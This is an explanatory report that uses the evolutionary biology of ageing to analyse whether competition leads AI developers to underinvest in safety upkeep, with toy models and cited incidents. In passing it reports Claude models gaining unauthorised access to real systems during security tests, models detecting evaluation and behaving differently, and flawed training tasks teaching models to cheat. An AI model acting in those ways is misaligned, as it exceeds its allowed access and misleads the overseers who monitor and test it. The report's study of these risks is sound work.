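# Competitive selection and underinvestment in AI safety maintenance

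## The claim that competition starves AI safety upkeep

AI safety upkeep, or safety maintenance, is the recurring work that keeps existing protections effective as AI models, their uses and their attackers change. It includes monitoring models in use, retesting them after each change, updating the filters that block misuse, patching security holes and following up incidents. Developers are the organisations that train and deploy advanced models. The money, staff and computing power they use for upkeep could instead go into growth, meaning more capable models, more revenue or a larger market share.

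A common worry is that competition tilts this choice against upkeep. Industry insiders and critics told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the incentives to keep pushing ahead are worth trillions of dollars and will always outweigh safety. Others whom Mills cites, including President Trump, answer that companies face civil or criminal liability if their products are unsafe. Evolutionary biologists have worked for decades on the similar problem of why natural selection leaves animals with bodies that repair themselves incompletely and so grow old. Their theories help show what the worry about AI depends on.

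### What upkeep consists of

After a developer builds a protection, it has to keep that protection working for as long as anyone uses the model. For example, engineers can train a misuse classifier, a program that reads the traffic to and from a model and blocks dangerous requests. Once it is in service, somebody has to retrain it when attackers find wordings that slip past, and check that it is running. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those classifiers did not run until April 2026 on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with the models and rate them. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.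 Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

Test results go out of date too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons to test again after release. Developers mostly run the early tests in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently elsewhere. Testing starts again with each new version. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists new tests covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), although the company concluded that this model did not go beyond its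 most capable existing one.

Developers also have to monitor the models their own staff use. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automated monitoring of internal coding sessions and proposed code changes. For security, a company can configure its computing clusters once to block outbound traffic, but it keeps adding servers and accounts, and new attackers keep appearing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes infrastructure growing too fast for a fixed-size security effort to keep up.

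Incident follow-up may be the least glamorous of these jobs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider sweep of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but the company still didn't find a January incident until August. A company sets up a reporting channel once, and having one doesn't replace this review.

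The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, treats all this work as continuous. Its text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits signatories to run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a widening of user access. They also commit to monitor models already on the market and to take serious incidents into account. According to the code, incident work has to begin before any incident because the relevant information is scattered, and a developer may lose or overwrite it before learning that something went wrong.

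### Why upkeep is easy to put off

No harm occurs whether a filter stops every attack or nobody attacks, so managers cannot easily tell from results whether last year's upkeep was worth the money. A new product's effect on revenue can be visible within weeks.

Neglect can be just as hard to notice. Anthropic published its February risk report while the contractor gap was still open, and rated the risk from its models "very low", which it has since changed to "low". After finding the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every human message from the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Eleven months without the filters had done no visible harm, so a company that had skipped the checks on purpose would have seemed to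 save money safely. The gap was an accident, and The Next Web's account does not link it to competition. But it lasted that long at a developer that had invested in the protection, and finding it led Anthropic to consider other such gaps more likely.

Outsiders have even less information. After the July disclosures, the office of US Representative Casar pressed Anthropic on whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A company can answer that question well only if it has kept the records and paid for a person or an automated system to read them.

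### The argument in four premises

That upkeep is easy to postpone does not by itself make competition the culprit, since a monopolist could postpone it too. The argument about competition needs four premises:

1. Upkeep and growth draw on one limited budget of money, skilled people and computing power.
2. Growth pays early and upkeep pays late.
3. Developers that grow faster displace the others, or the others imitate them.
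4. Much of the cost of neglect falls after the contest is decided, or on people outside the company.

If all four hold, upkeep settles below the level that the developers themselves, or society, would want.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. A developer has $1 million to spend. Spending it on upkeep would prevent $6 million of damage two years from now. If the developer is still in the contest by then, it would bear 40% of that damage, and users and bystanders would bear the rest. There is a 50% chance that it will have lost the contest and would bear none of it. The upkeep is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 × $6 million, or $1.2 million, to the developer. Spending the money on growth would bring in $1.5 million this year, including $400,000 from customers taken from rivals. The developer chooses growth, although the upkeep would have been worth $6 million to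 everyone combined.

Changing any one premise changes the developer's choice. With a second million to spend, the developer would pay for both, since each returns more than it costs. If the upkeep paid off this year, before anyone could lose the contest, it would be worth $2.4 million to the developer. If customers could not be won from rivals, growth would bring in only $1.1 million, slightly less than upkeep. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, upkeep would be worth $3 million even with a 50% chance of losing the contest. The argument therefore gets weaker as courts make developers pay for more of the damage.

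There is some direct evidence that safety upkeep and product development draw on a shared budget. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. The same people could evidently do either kind of work, and assigning them to upkeep meant giving up some growth. The episode also counts against the simple claim that competing developers neglect upkeep, because Anthropic made this tradeoff while competing intensely, months before the July disclosures. But it did so after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, which fits the idea that upkeep tends to lag.

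The conclusion that developers invest too little in upkeep can be judged by two standards, which can give different answers. One is the level developers would choose if they could set a single level for all of them. The other is the level society would choose, which could be far higher, because a developer has little commercial reason to count harm to people who are neither its customers nor likely to sue it. Economists estimate the social standard by asking what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economics paper on how much to spend to prevent an AI catastrophe, starts from the figure of $10 million or more per life that US agencies use when they set safety policy. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. An earlier model of the same type estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of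 GDP to avoid Covid-19, assuming a death rate of 0.44%. Developers could all be satisfied with their own upkeep and still do far less than society would choose.

### Selection, strategy and imitation

Competition could push upkeep down by three different routes, and they call for different evidence.

Selection is a change in a population that occurs because some members survive, expand or are copied more than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants multiply at different rates. Nobody has to intend the result. Suppose that two developers with equal budgets spend 10% and 20% of them on safety upkeep, and that their budgets grow by 50% and 30% a year respectively. After five years, the share of their combined budget that goes to upkeep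 has fallen from 15% to about 13%, although neither developer has changed its policy. Showing that this happens in practice would require evidence that developers who spend a smaller share on upkeep grow faster, and that they continue to do so as they grow.

Strategic choice can reduce safety work even if no company wins or loses, provided executives look ahead. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe one company cutting safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own testing to keep up. All of them end up with less safety than they would prefer and much the same relative positions as before. A developer in this position should welcome a limit that also binds its rivals, and Anthropic has called for a verifiable mechanism by which the whole industry would pace itself. This public statement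 fits the strategic account, but it is modest evidence because Anthropic is an interested party.

Executives can copy a rival with less thought than it takes to plan a strategy. Companies copy whatever the most successful firm seems to be doing, often without working out why it succeeded. They can easily see a rival's release dates and new features but not the hours it spends reading transcripts, so copying will tend to spread speed more readily than care. Copying can also spread care, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed its filter failure partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap.

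Writers on AI have applied evolutionary ideas mostly to the models. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will spread AI systems with dangerous traits, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that choices by developers, consumers and regulators determine which models people use, ban or copy. Selection on companies is a separate matter, since how careful a company is does not settle whether its models have bad traits. Competition also does not have to lower safety in every case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, accepts that reasonable choices by each party can produce a less safe result for all, but argues that analysts have to establish this effect in each setting.

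### Too little is not the same as less each year

The argument predicts that upkeep will be lower than it should be, which can be true even if upkeep rises every year. In the example of the two developers, the industry's total spending on upkeep grows fivefold in five years while upkeep's share of the budget shrinks.

Upkeep can grow and still fall behind the need for it. This happened with Anthropic's training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. Flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat, so the company vets them. Anthropic says that its vetting tools developed with each generation of models, from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment. By the spring of 2026 it was nevertheless producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged more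 than 10% of the environments in use for problems. Conversely, if automation makes checking cheaper, a developer could spend less and be better protected. A rising or falling budget therefore can't show whether upkeep is underfunded without an estimate of how much the models need.

### Why ageing is the comparison

Ageing is the best-studied case in which selection favours incomplete repair. Biologists define senescence as the bodily deterioration that lowers an organism's survival or reproduction as it gets older, a definition that *The evolution of ageing* (Mc Auley, 2024) describes as broadly accepted. The Royal Society of Biology's *The sense behind senescence* explains that there is no particular reason why a body could not last indefinitely, but that making it last takes a lot of resources. According to the disposable soma theory (soma is Greek for body), selection favours putting less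 energy into repair than lasting survival would need, because reproduction draws on the same limited supply.

Fitness is the measure of success that selection raises. In a freely expanding population, it is the rate at which a lineage multiplies. Where crowding reduces births uniformly, it is the expected number of offspring over a lifetime. Outside danger, or extrinsic mortality, is the risk of death that an organism's own upkeep cannot reduce, such as the risk from predators. For an AI developer, the counterpart would be the risk of a rival's breakthrough or a collapse in funding, which monitoring and patching would not prevent.

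*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) attributes the body's incomplete repair to limited resources and to selection favoring short-term over long-term benefits. These causes closely resemble the AI argument's premises of a shared budget and late returns. The paper also describes how damage weakens the capacity for repair, so that further damage builds up faster. A body can therefore decline at an increasing rate without changing how it divides its energy, and the same might happen to a developer whose monitoring tools are faulty.

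No author appears to have applied disposable soma theory to AI developers. The comparison combines two literatures that developed separately, one on animal lifespans and one on races between companies and states. It also brings in disputes from biology. Mc Auley finds evidence for each of the classic theories of ageing but no consensus on which explains it best, and notes that in some models more external danger leads to slower ageing, whereas the classic theories predict faster ageing. Biologists can therefore test whether the reasoning is sound and under what conditions it holds, but only evidence about developers can show whether they meet those conditions.

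## How a limited budget and outside danger set the level of repair

The biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed disposable soma theory in 1977 and developed it with Robin Holliday in 1979. A cell makes fewer errors in copying its DNA and building its proteins when it uses more energy to check them. Kirkwood suggested that an animal can benefit from doing less of this checking in most of its body and using the energy saved to grow and breed sooner. He later extended the reasoning from accuracy inside cells to all kinds of bodily upkeep.

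### Why the best level of repair is incomplete

Kirkwood and Cremer (1982), in *Cytogerontology Since 1881*, start from the fact that no species is free of accidental death. Even a body that never wore out would have a limited life expectancy, and when an animal dies, whatever it put into maintaining itself is lost. An animal that puts too little into repair may break down before it breeds. One that keeps itself in better condition than its likely lifetime requires wastes energy that could have gone into faster growth or more offspring. The best level of repair lies between these extremes and is too low for the body to last indefinitely, so damage builds up and the animal ages.

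If accidents kill half the adults of a species every year, fewer than one in a thousand survive ten years. Repairs that help only after ten years therefore benefit almost none of the animals that make them. According to Kirkwood and Cremer, accidents kill so many animals in most species that biologists rarely see obvious old age in the wild.

The germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, needs a higher standard of repair than the rest of the body because uncorrected errors there would accumulate over generations. Kirkwood and Cremer, following the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, describe the rest of the body as a side branch off this line. An AI developer also carries some things forward, such as its training code and the skills of its staff, and soon discards others, such as the filters around a model it plans to retire within a year. If the comparison holds, the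 developer will maintain the code better than the filters, even though some users still depend on the old model.

Weismann first argued, in an 1881 lecture, that death benefits a species by clearing away worn-out individuals, who would otherwise take the place of sound ones. The biologist Peter Medawar later pointed out that this was circular, because it assumed that older individuals were already worn out. Kirkwood's theory treats deterioration as a side effect of using energy for things other than repair, so ageing doesn't have to benefit anybody.

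Energy does not have to be scarce, either. Kirkwood and Cremer note that an animal with plenty of food should still put the extra into reproduction, as long as this improves its fitness more than extra repair would. The same applies to the limited budget assumed in the AI argument. A developer that raises several billion dollars more may spend none of it on upkeep if it can still find better-paying ways to grow. In the earlier example, the developer with $1 million spent a second million on upkeep only because it had just one growth project to pay for.

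Biologists have not settled whether accumulated damage causes ageing. Mc Auley cites experiments in which mice lived about as long as usual despite high levels of damage from free radicals, reactive molecules that harm cells. This is a problem for disposable soma theory as an account of how bodies fail, but less of a problem for its reasoning about budgets, which applies to any upkeep that uses resources and prevents some later loss.

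### A toy model with two answers

A small model, made up for this report, illustrates how outside danger affects the choice between growth and repair. An animal spends a share u of its budget on growth, including reproduction, and the rest, 1 − u, on repair. It has bu offspring a year, where b is the number it would have if it spent everything on growth. Its yearly death rate is μ + δu², where μ is the outside danger, which repair does not affect, and δu² is the danger from neglecting repair. Because u is squared, the first cuts in repair add little to the death rate and later cuts add more.

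If crowding reduces everyone's births in the same proportion, the right measure of fitness is lifetime output, R0. An animal with a death rate of μ + δu² lives for 1/(μ + δu²) years on average, so

R0 = bu / (μ + δu²).

Putting a larger share u of the budget into growth brings more births per year but fewer years of life. These effects balance when the death rate from neglect, δu², equals the death rate from outside danger, μ. The best growth share is therefore u = √(μ/δ), up to a ceiling of 1. If δ is 0.16 and μ is 0.01, the animal does best with 25% of its budget in growth and 75% in repair. The best repair share falls to 50% if μ rises to 0.04, and to zero if it rises to 0.16.

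In a population that expands freely, fitness is instead the growth rate, which is births minus deaths:

r = bu − μ − δu².

Outside danger now lowers r by the same amount whatever the animal does, so it doesn't affect which choice is best. The slope of r is b − 2δu, which does not depend on μ and reaches zero at u = b/(2δ). With b = 0.2, the best growth share is 62.5%, which leaves 37.5% for repair.

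| Outside danger (μ) | Best repair share if crowding limits births | Best repair share in free expansion | Growth rate in free expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% | 37.5% | 5.25% a year |
| 0.04 | 50% | 37.5% | 2.25% a year |
| 0.16 | 0% | 37.5% | −9.75% a year |

In the last row, b = 0.2 is too low for animals in such a dangerous place to replace themselves, whatever they do. A repair share of 37.5% only makes them die out as slowly as possible. They could persist there if b were above 0.32, but then the best repair share would be zero on both measures.

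If the population can grow at all, free expansion never favours more repair than crowded births do. Growth requires b²/(4δ) > μ, and b/(2δ), the best growth share in free expansion, is then greater than √(μ/δ), the best share under crowding, unless both have hit the ceiling. Free expansion also favours incomplete repair when there is no outside danger, because offspring born early can start multiplying early. This result does not depend on accidental death, which is where Kirkwood and Cremer's argument begins. Under crowded births, the best repair share approaches 100% as outside danger disappears.

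The toy model leaves out ageing, since an animal in it runs the same risk of death every year. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, modelled animals whose risk of death rises with age. The animals first grow and then reproduce, and they put a fixed share of their energy into repair throughout their lives. The researchers searched for the combination of repair share and age at maturity that no rival combination could displace. More outside danger lowered the repair share when crowding reduced births, and left it unchanged when crowding cut survival equally at all ages. Both of the toy model's results therefore still hold when ageing is added.

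### How crowding makes outside danger matter

Dańko and colleagues explain the difference by a mechanism they call compensation. In a dangerous environment a population stays small, so its members suffer less from crowding.

Suppose again that crowding reduces births in the toy model and that b is 0.2. With an outside danger of 0.01, the population keeps rising until crowding has cut births by 60%. With a danger of 0.04, it stops rising when crowding has cut them by only 20%. Energy put into growth therefore produces far fewer offspring in the safe, crowded population, and repair becomes the better use of energy.

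Suppose instead that crowding adds the same amount to every animal's death rate. With an outside danger of 0.01, the population grows until crowding adds 0.0525. With a danger of 0.04, crowding adds only 0.0225. Outside danger and crowding together add 0.0625 in both cases, so the best repair share stays at 37.5%.

### The dispute over Williams's hypothesis

Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, predicted that species whose adults die at a higher rate would age faster. Biologists have usually taken this to mean that more outside danger leads to faster ageing. Kirkwood and Cremer expected the same, arguing that a species with many accidental deaths should invest less in each body and breed faster.

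The mathematical theory of ageing did not bear this out. W. D. Hamilton, who laid its foundations in 1966, used the growth rate as his measure of fitness. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, show what follows from the equation that defines r when animals of different ages have different prospects:

Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) = 1.

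Here l(x) is the chance of surviving from birth to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. The factor e^(−rx) gives later offspring less weight, because each newborn is a smaller share of a population that has grown. Extra danger τ at every age multiplies the chance of surviving to age x by e^(−τx), so r + τ replaces r in the exponent. The sum must still equal 1, so r falls by exactly τ and every age keeps the same weight. Selection therefore favors a gene that improves repair at age ten as strongly as it did before the danger rose.

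This undermines the simple argument from the rarity of old animals. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2017), in *The rarity of survival to old age does not drive the evolution of senescence*, argue that selection depends on the stable age distribution, the mix of ages that a population settles into, and not directly on how many individuals live to be old. Danger that strikes all ages equally makes old animals rarer among those born in a given year. But it also slows the population's growth, so fewer young animals join each year and the mix of ages stays the same.

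*Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) illustrates the cancellation with imaginary bats and mice. Both species have five offspring each time they breed. A bat has a 60% chance of surviving to each breeding season, and a mouse has a 20% chance. In each species, a fast-ageing type breeds once and dies, while a slow-ageing type can breed a second time if it survives. The chance to breed again raises a mouse's expected lifetime offspring from 1 to 1.2, a gain of 20%. It raises a bat's from 3 to 4.8, a gain of 60%, so slow ageing appears to benefit bats three times as much.

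But the bat population is also multiplying three times as fast, so a bat born one season later makes up a much smaller fraction of it. When de Vries and colleagues measured success by growth rate, the slow-ageing type had a 17% advantage in both species, because the lower value of the bats' second litter exactly cancelled their better chance of having one.

No population can triple every season for long, and the outcome depends on what stops the growth. If crowding makes breeding harder for everyone but leaves adults unharmed, 36% of slow-ageing bats still live to breed twice, compared with 4% of slow-ageing mice. Late offspring also lose less of their value, because the population is no longer growing. Williams's prediction then holds, and the bats gain more from slow ageing than the mice do. If crowding kills bats before they can breed again, they lose that advantage.

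But biologists have argued about the prediction for decades. In *Evolutionary ecology of senescence and a reassessment of Williams' 'extrinsic mortality' hypothesis* (2019), Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown concluded that formal theory shows the idea is wrong, and that it has prospered because it explains patterns in nature intuitively. Troy Day and Peter Abrams objected. Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, credit them with the point that outside danger can affect the evolution of ageing even if it strikes all ages equally, provided that crowding affects fertility. Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow (2020) responded with *George C. Williams’ problematic model of selection and senescence: Time to move on*.

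De Vries and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to what each side counts as outside danger. They imagine an experimenter who removes adult flies from a population to raise its death rate. The remaining flies have more room and survive better, so the overall death rate returns to where it started, and the flies do not evolve to age any faster. One biologist could conclude that outside danger has no effect on ageing, while another could say the experiment failed because the flies never faced a higher death rate. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both views. On either view, predicting the level of repair requires knowing both that danger has increased and how the rest of the population responds.

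### When more danger favours slower ageing

De Vries and colleagues also tested ten kinds of crowding in a more realistic model. They set a fast type, whose risk of death rises exponentially with age, against a slow type that never ages but has fewer offspring. At each level of outside danger, they calculated how many offspring the slow type needed to win.

In three of the ten scenarios, crowding reduced survival equally at all ages, and outside danger made no difference. In four others, crowding reduced births or kept young animals from finding a place, and the slow type needed more offspring to win as danger rose, as Williams predicted. In the last three, crowding killed only adults or only the oldest animals, and the slow type needed fewer offspring to win as danger rose. Within each group, it made no difference whether crowding acted steadily or through occasional crashes.

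In a safe environment, many deaths come from crowding, which mainly kills the old. In a dangerous one, more deaths strike at random, so older animals are at less of a disadvantage and a durable body is more likely to be worth the resources it takes. De Vries and colleagues define this reversed pattern by how investment in survival changes as danger rises, so animals in dangerous places could still repair themselves very little. They also admit that it is odd to imagine an animal that never ages but becomes more vulnerable to crowding as it gets older.

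Dańko and his co-authors found the same reversal in their 2017 model when crowding hit older animals hardest. More outside danger raised the repair share, but the effect on ageing was small. They suspect the effect was small because the animals in the model had to keep the same repair share for life.

Williams's prediction is therefore conditional, and the remaining question is how often its condition holds. De Vries and colleagues note that comparisons across species broadly support the prediction, which may be indirect evidence that crowding usually harms the young. Individual cases, such as opossums and guppies, give conflicting evidence. English and Nakagawa (2023), in *Getting old gracefully, and risk of dying before getting there*, caution that biologists often struggle to measure in the field whether crowding affects survival or births, and at which ages. Anyone applying the rule to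 companies has the same difficulty and far fewer cases to study.

### Crowded and expanding markets

A crowded market resembles the case in which crowding reduces births. Developers compete for a fairly fixed number of customers, and each additional dollar of growth spending wins fewer of them as the market fills up. In such a market, outside danger should affect how much developers spend on upkeep. A developer that may well fail soon for reasons unrelated to its safety work has little to gain from preventing an incident several years away, while a secure developer has more to gain. Making developers more secure would then increase the share of their budgets that goes to upkeep.

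An expanding market is closer to the case of free growth. New customers arrive quickly enough that one developer's gains do not much reduce another's, and early revenue pays for further growth. Greater security would then not change the upkeep share, which depends on the returns to growth and the harm from neglect. In the toy model with δ = 0.16, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the best repair share from 37.5% to about 69%, and raising b to 0.3 lowers it to about 6%. If AI developers are in such a market, lower returns to growth would increase upkeep more than a promise of stable funding would.

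Real markets can be a mixture, with plentiful customers but scarce skilled engineers and computing power. Dańko, Burger and colleagues found a similar range in biology, from crowding that affects only the young to crowding that affects all ages equally. As crowding spread to adults, outside danger had less effect on the outcome, and the best repair share fell. Between these extremes, neither lifetime output nor growth rate was the right measure of fitness. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the best level of AI safety maintenance by treating the industry as one type of market.

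It also matters which companies crowding hurts. High computing costs may keep out new developers while leaving established ones unharmed, much as crowding can keep young animals from finding a territory. Among ants, many queens die while founding a colony, and competition from established colonies makes founding harder, but a queen whose colony has grown large is comparatively safe. Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler expect slow ageing to evolve under these conditions. By analogy, established AI developers that newcomers can't easily threaten should invest more in upkeep. If a crowded market instead hurt established developers most, perhaps because investor-funded newcomers undercut their prices, the reversed pattern could apply.

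The formula for lifetime output would also apply to a manager who wants to maximise total profit over the company's life, even if no company ever displaced another. Investors usually prefer profit now to the same profit later, a preference that the animal models leave out. In the toy model, this impatience has exactly the same effect as outside danger. If future profit loses value at a yearly discount rate ρ, the best growth share becomes √((μ + ρ)/δ). With an outside danger of 0.01, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the best repair share from 75% to 50%. A developer in no danger of failing could therefore spend little on upkeep because its investors are impatient.

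### What counts as outside danger for a developer

A developer's outside dangers could include a rival's breakthrough, a collapse in funding, or a disaster at another company that leads governments to restrict the whole industry. Unlike μ in the toy model, none of these is entirely independent of what the developer does.

A developer that spends more on growth faces less threat of being overtaken. Suppose that spending the whole budget on growth would lower the yearly risk of failure by 0.04, and spending half would lower it by 0.02. In the expanding version of the model, growth then reduces risk as well as bringing in revenue, so the best growth share rises to (0.2 + 0.04)/0.32, or 75%, and the repair share falls from 37.5% to 25%. A race for the lead can therefore reduce repair even in an expanding market, where a fixed outside danger would have no effect on it.

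A developer can lose funding because of a recession or because investors lose interest in AI generally, and its safety record would do little to prevent either. But investors may also leave because of an incident at the developer itself. Upkeep can reduce the risk of losing funding this way, so that risk counts as danger from neglect. Treating every loss of funding as outside danger would understate the value of upkeep.

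Outside danger can also depend on upkeep, since attackers can choose poorly defended targets. De Vries and colleagues note that when frail animals are more likely to die from an outside threat, more of that threat can favour slower ageing. The toy model behaves the same way if a developer that spends everything on growth is five times as exposed to attack as one that spends everything on upkeep. With an outside death rate of μ(1 + 4u²), the best repair share in an expanding market rises from 50% when μ is 0.01 to about 69% when μ is 0.04.

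*Predation has small, short-term, and in certain conditions random effects* (Lenart, Bienertová-Vašků and Berec, 2021) describes a simulation of predators and prey that only partly supports this idea. The 1,000 simulated prey had fewer offspring if they aged more slowly. They evolved faster ageing when predators also caught young, healthy prey. When predators caught mainly weak prey, ageing evolved much as it did without predators, rather than slowing as the toy model would suggest. When the predators could evolve too, the effect of predation gradually disappeared. Attackers and rival companies also change their behaviour, probably much faster than predators evolve, so the outside danger to a developer is unlikely to stay constant long enough for upkeep to settle at a single best level.

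A disaster at a rival comes closest to true outside danger, because a developer can't prevent it by working on its own models. But the danger depends on how much the rival spends on upkeep, and the rival faces the same choice. Suppose two identical developers in a crowded market each face an outside danger of 0.01 and would do best to spend 75% of their budgets on upkeep. Now let each one's neglect, u, add 0.12u² to the other's yearly risk of being shut down. Each developer then has less reason to maintain its own models, and cutting its upkeep increases the danger to the other. Both end up spending 50% on upkeep and facing an outside danger of 0.04, three-quarters of which comes from the other's neglect.

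## Why costs that come late are weakly selected against

In the toy model of repair, neglect poses the same danger every year. But much of the harm from poor upkeep takes longer to appear, and selection acts more weakly against harm the later in life it comes. According to Mc Auley, the biologists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane understood this before Peter Medawar built a theory of ageing on it in 1952.

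### From Medawar to Hamilton

Huntington's disease is an inherited and always fatal disorder of the nervous system. As Austad and Hoffman (2018) explain in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, it usually strikes during or after the child-bearing years, so many carriers have passed on the gene before they fall ill. Medawar argued that the same is true of any mutation that does its harm late. New mutations keep arising, most of them are harmful, and selection against the late-acting ones is too weak to stop them from building up over the generations. Biologists call this mutation accumulation.

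George Williams added in 1957 that selection can spread a gene that does harm late in life, if the gene also helps its carriers when they are young. He imagined a gene that helped bones to calcify during growth and later hardened the arteries. Nobody knew of a real example at the time. Biologists now call this combination of early benefit and late harm antagonistic pleiotropy.

Hamilton worked out in 1966 how quickly selection weakens with age. His result follows from the equation for r in the previous section:

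Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) = 1.

Let p(a) be the chance that an individual of age a survives another year. To reach any age above a, an individual has to get through that year, so a 1% rise in p(a) raises l(x) by 1% at every later age and leaves it unchanged at earlier ones. The sum would then exceed 1, and r has to rise to bring it back. For small changes, the size of the rise is

dr / d ln p(a) = S(a) / T,

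where

S(a) = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x), summed over ages x above a,

T = Σ x e^(−rx) l(x) m(x), summed over all ages.

The left-hand side is the change in the growth rate for a small proportional change in survival at age a. S(a) is the share of an individual's expected reproduction that comes after age a, with later offspring discounted if the population is growing. T is the average age of parents when their offspring are born. T does not depend on a, so the strength of selection changes with age only through S(a). Before an animal first breeds, S(a) is 1 and selection on survival is strongest. S(a) then falls with each breeding season and reaches zero after the last one.

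Suppose animals in a population of constant size breed every year from age one and have an 80% chance of surviving each year. The generation time, T, is then five years. Improving survival by 1% at age one adds 0.16 percentage points to the yearly growth rate, but the same improvement at age ten adds only 0.02.

Some theorists reject r as the measure of fitness. Mc Auley describes an alternative based on how quickly a population returns to its former size after a disturbance, under which selection can also be strong late in life.

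### How large an early gain has to be

Hamilton's formula covers small changes in survival. For a total failure, comparing lifetime output directly is easier. Suppose the animals in the example have the same number of offspring in every year of life. They have a 0.8^10, or 10.7%, chance of living past year 10, so 10.7% of their expected lifetime output comes after that year. A design that fails completely after year 10 keeps the other 89.3%. Selection therefore favors it if it raises output in the first ten years by more than 12%.

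With a 95% chance of surviving each year, 59.9% of expected output comes after year 10, so a design that fails at that point would have to raise its earlier output by more than 149% to make up for the loss. Growth reduces the required increase because it lowers the value of later offspring.

| Yearly survival | Population growth | Weight of output after year 10 | Early gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
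| 80% | none | 10.7% | 12% |
| 95% | none | 59.9% | 149% |
| 95% | 10% a year | 23.1% | 30% |
| 95% | 18.75% a year | 10.7% | 12% |

The last row shows the cancellation described in the previous section. If survival rose from 80% to 95% at every age and nothing limited population size, the population would start growing by 18.75% a year, and late output would count for no more than before.

For an AI developer, output could be revenue. If a developer had only a 50% chance each year of staying in the competition, 12.5% of its expected revenue would come after year 3. A shortcut that ruined the developer at that point would still increase its total expected revenue if it raised revenue before then by more than about 14%.

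These figures assume steady output. If an animal's output rose by 10% with each year of age, 28% of its lifetime output would come after year 10 even at 80% survival, and the early gain would have to exceed 39%. A developer that expects its revenue to grow quickly therefore has more to lose from a late failure. But if the whole industry grows at the same rate and success is measured by market share, the growth cancels out and the original 12% applies.

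The timing of the harm also varies between individuals. Suppose that the flawed design fails after year 2 in half of the animals and after year 18 in the other half. The average is still year 10, but the expected loss at 80% survival rises from 10.7% to 33%, and the design now needs an early gain of 49%. In *Selection on Alleles Affecting Human Longevity and Late-Life Disease*, Drenos and Kirkwood (2010) simulated selection on *APOE*, a gene that affects the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. They found that selection against the riskiest version, ε4, was slow but not negligible, because the harm reaches people at a range of ages. A safeguard that usually takes years to fail could also fail within months at some developers, and those early failures would account for most of the pressure to maintain it.

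### Linked effects, late faults and budgets

Antagonistic pleiotropy, mutation accumulation and limited resources for repair can all leave a body in poor condition late in life, but each would need a different remedy.

In a budget trade-off, the late harm occurs because resources went elsewhere, so moving them back reduces it. For example, a developer that has neglected to retest its models can hire more testers.

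Faults that build up through mutation accumulation bring no early benefit, so correcting one takes only the work of finding and fixing it. The accidental gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters is similar. Spending money to look for such faults is useful.

In antagonistic pleiotropy, the same trait causes both the early benefit and the late harm, so spending more on upkeep can't separate them. In Williams's imaginary example, extra energy for repair might slow the damage to the arteries, but the gene would keep causing it. A developer whose training method linked benefit and harm in this way would have to give up the gain, find another method, or keep paying to contain the harm. In that case, an estimate of how much upkeep a given budget buys would be too optimistic.

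Late treatment can sometimes reduce a late cost without sacrificing the early benefit linked to it. Austad and Hoffman point out that some life-extending treatments in animals work even when they start after reproduction has finished. By then the animal has already had the early benefit, so losing it does no harm.

Austad and Hoffman also distinguish the two kinds of fault by how widely each should be shared. Harmful mutations accumulate by chance, so each lineage should end up with its own collection. If a limited number of biological processes help early in life and harm later, many species should share them. By analogy, accidental gaps should differ between developers, and a harmful side effect of a common training method should appear wherever developers use it.

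The categories can overlap. A gene might raise fertility by diverting energy from repair, in which case the budget trade-off explains why the two effects go together. Finding antagonistic pleiotropy also doesn't rule out mutation accumulation, since some genes behind ageing may have spread through selection and others by chance.

### Long-lived worms, mice, flies and yeast

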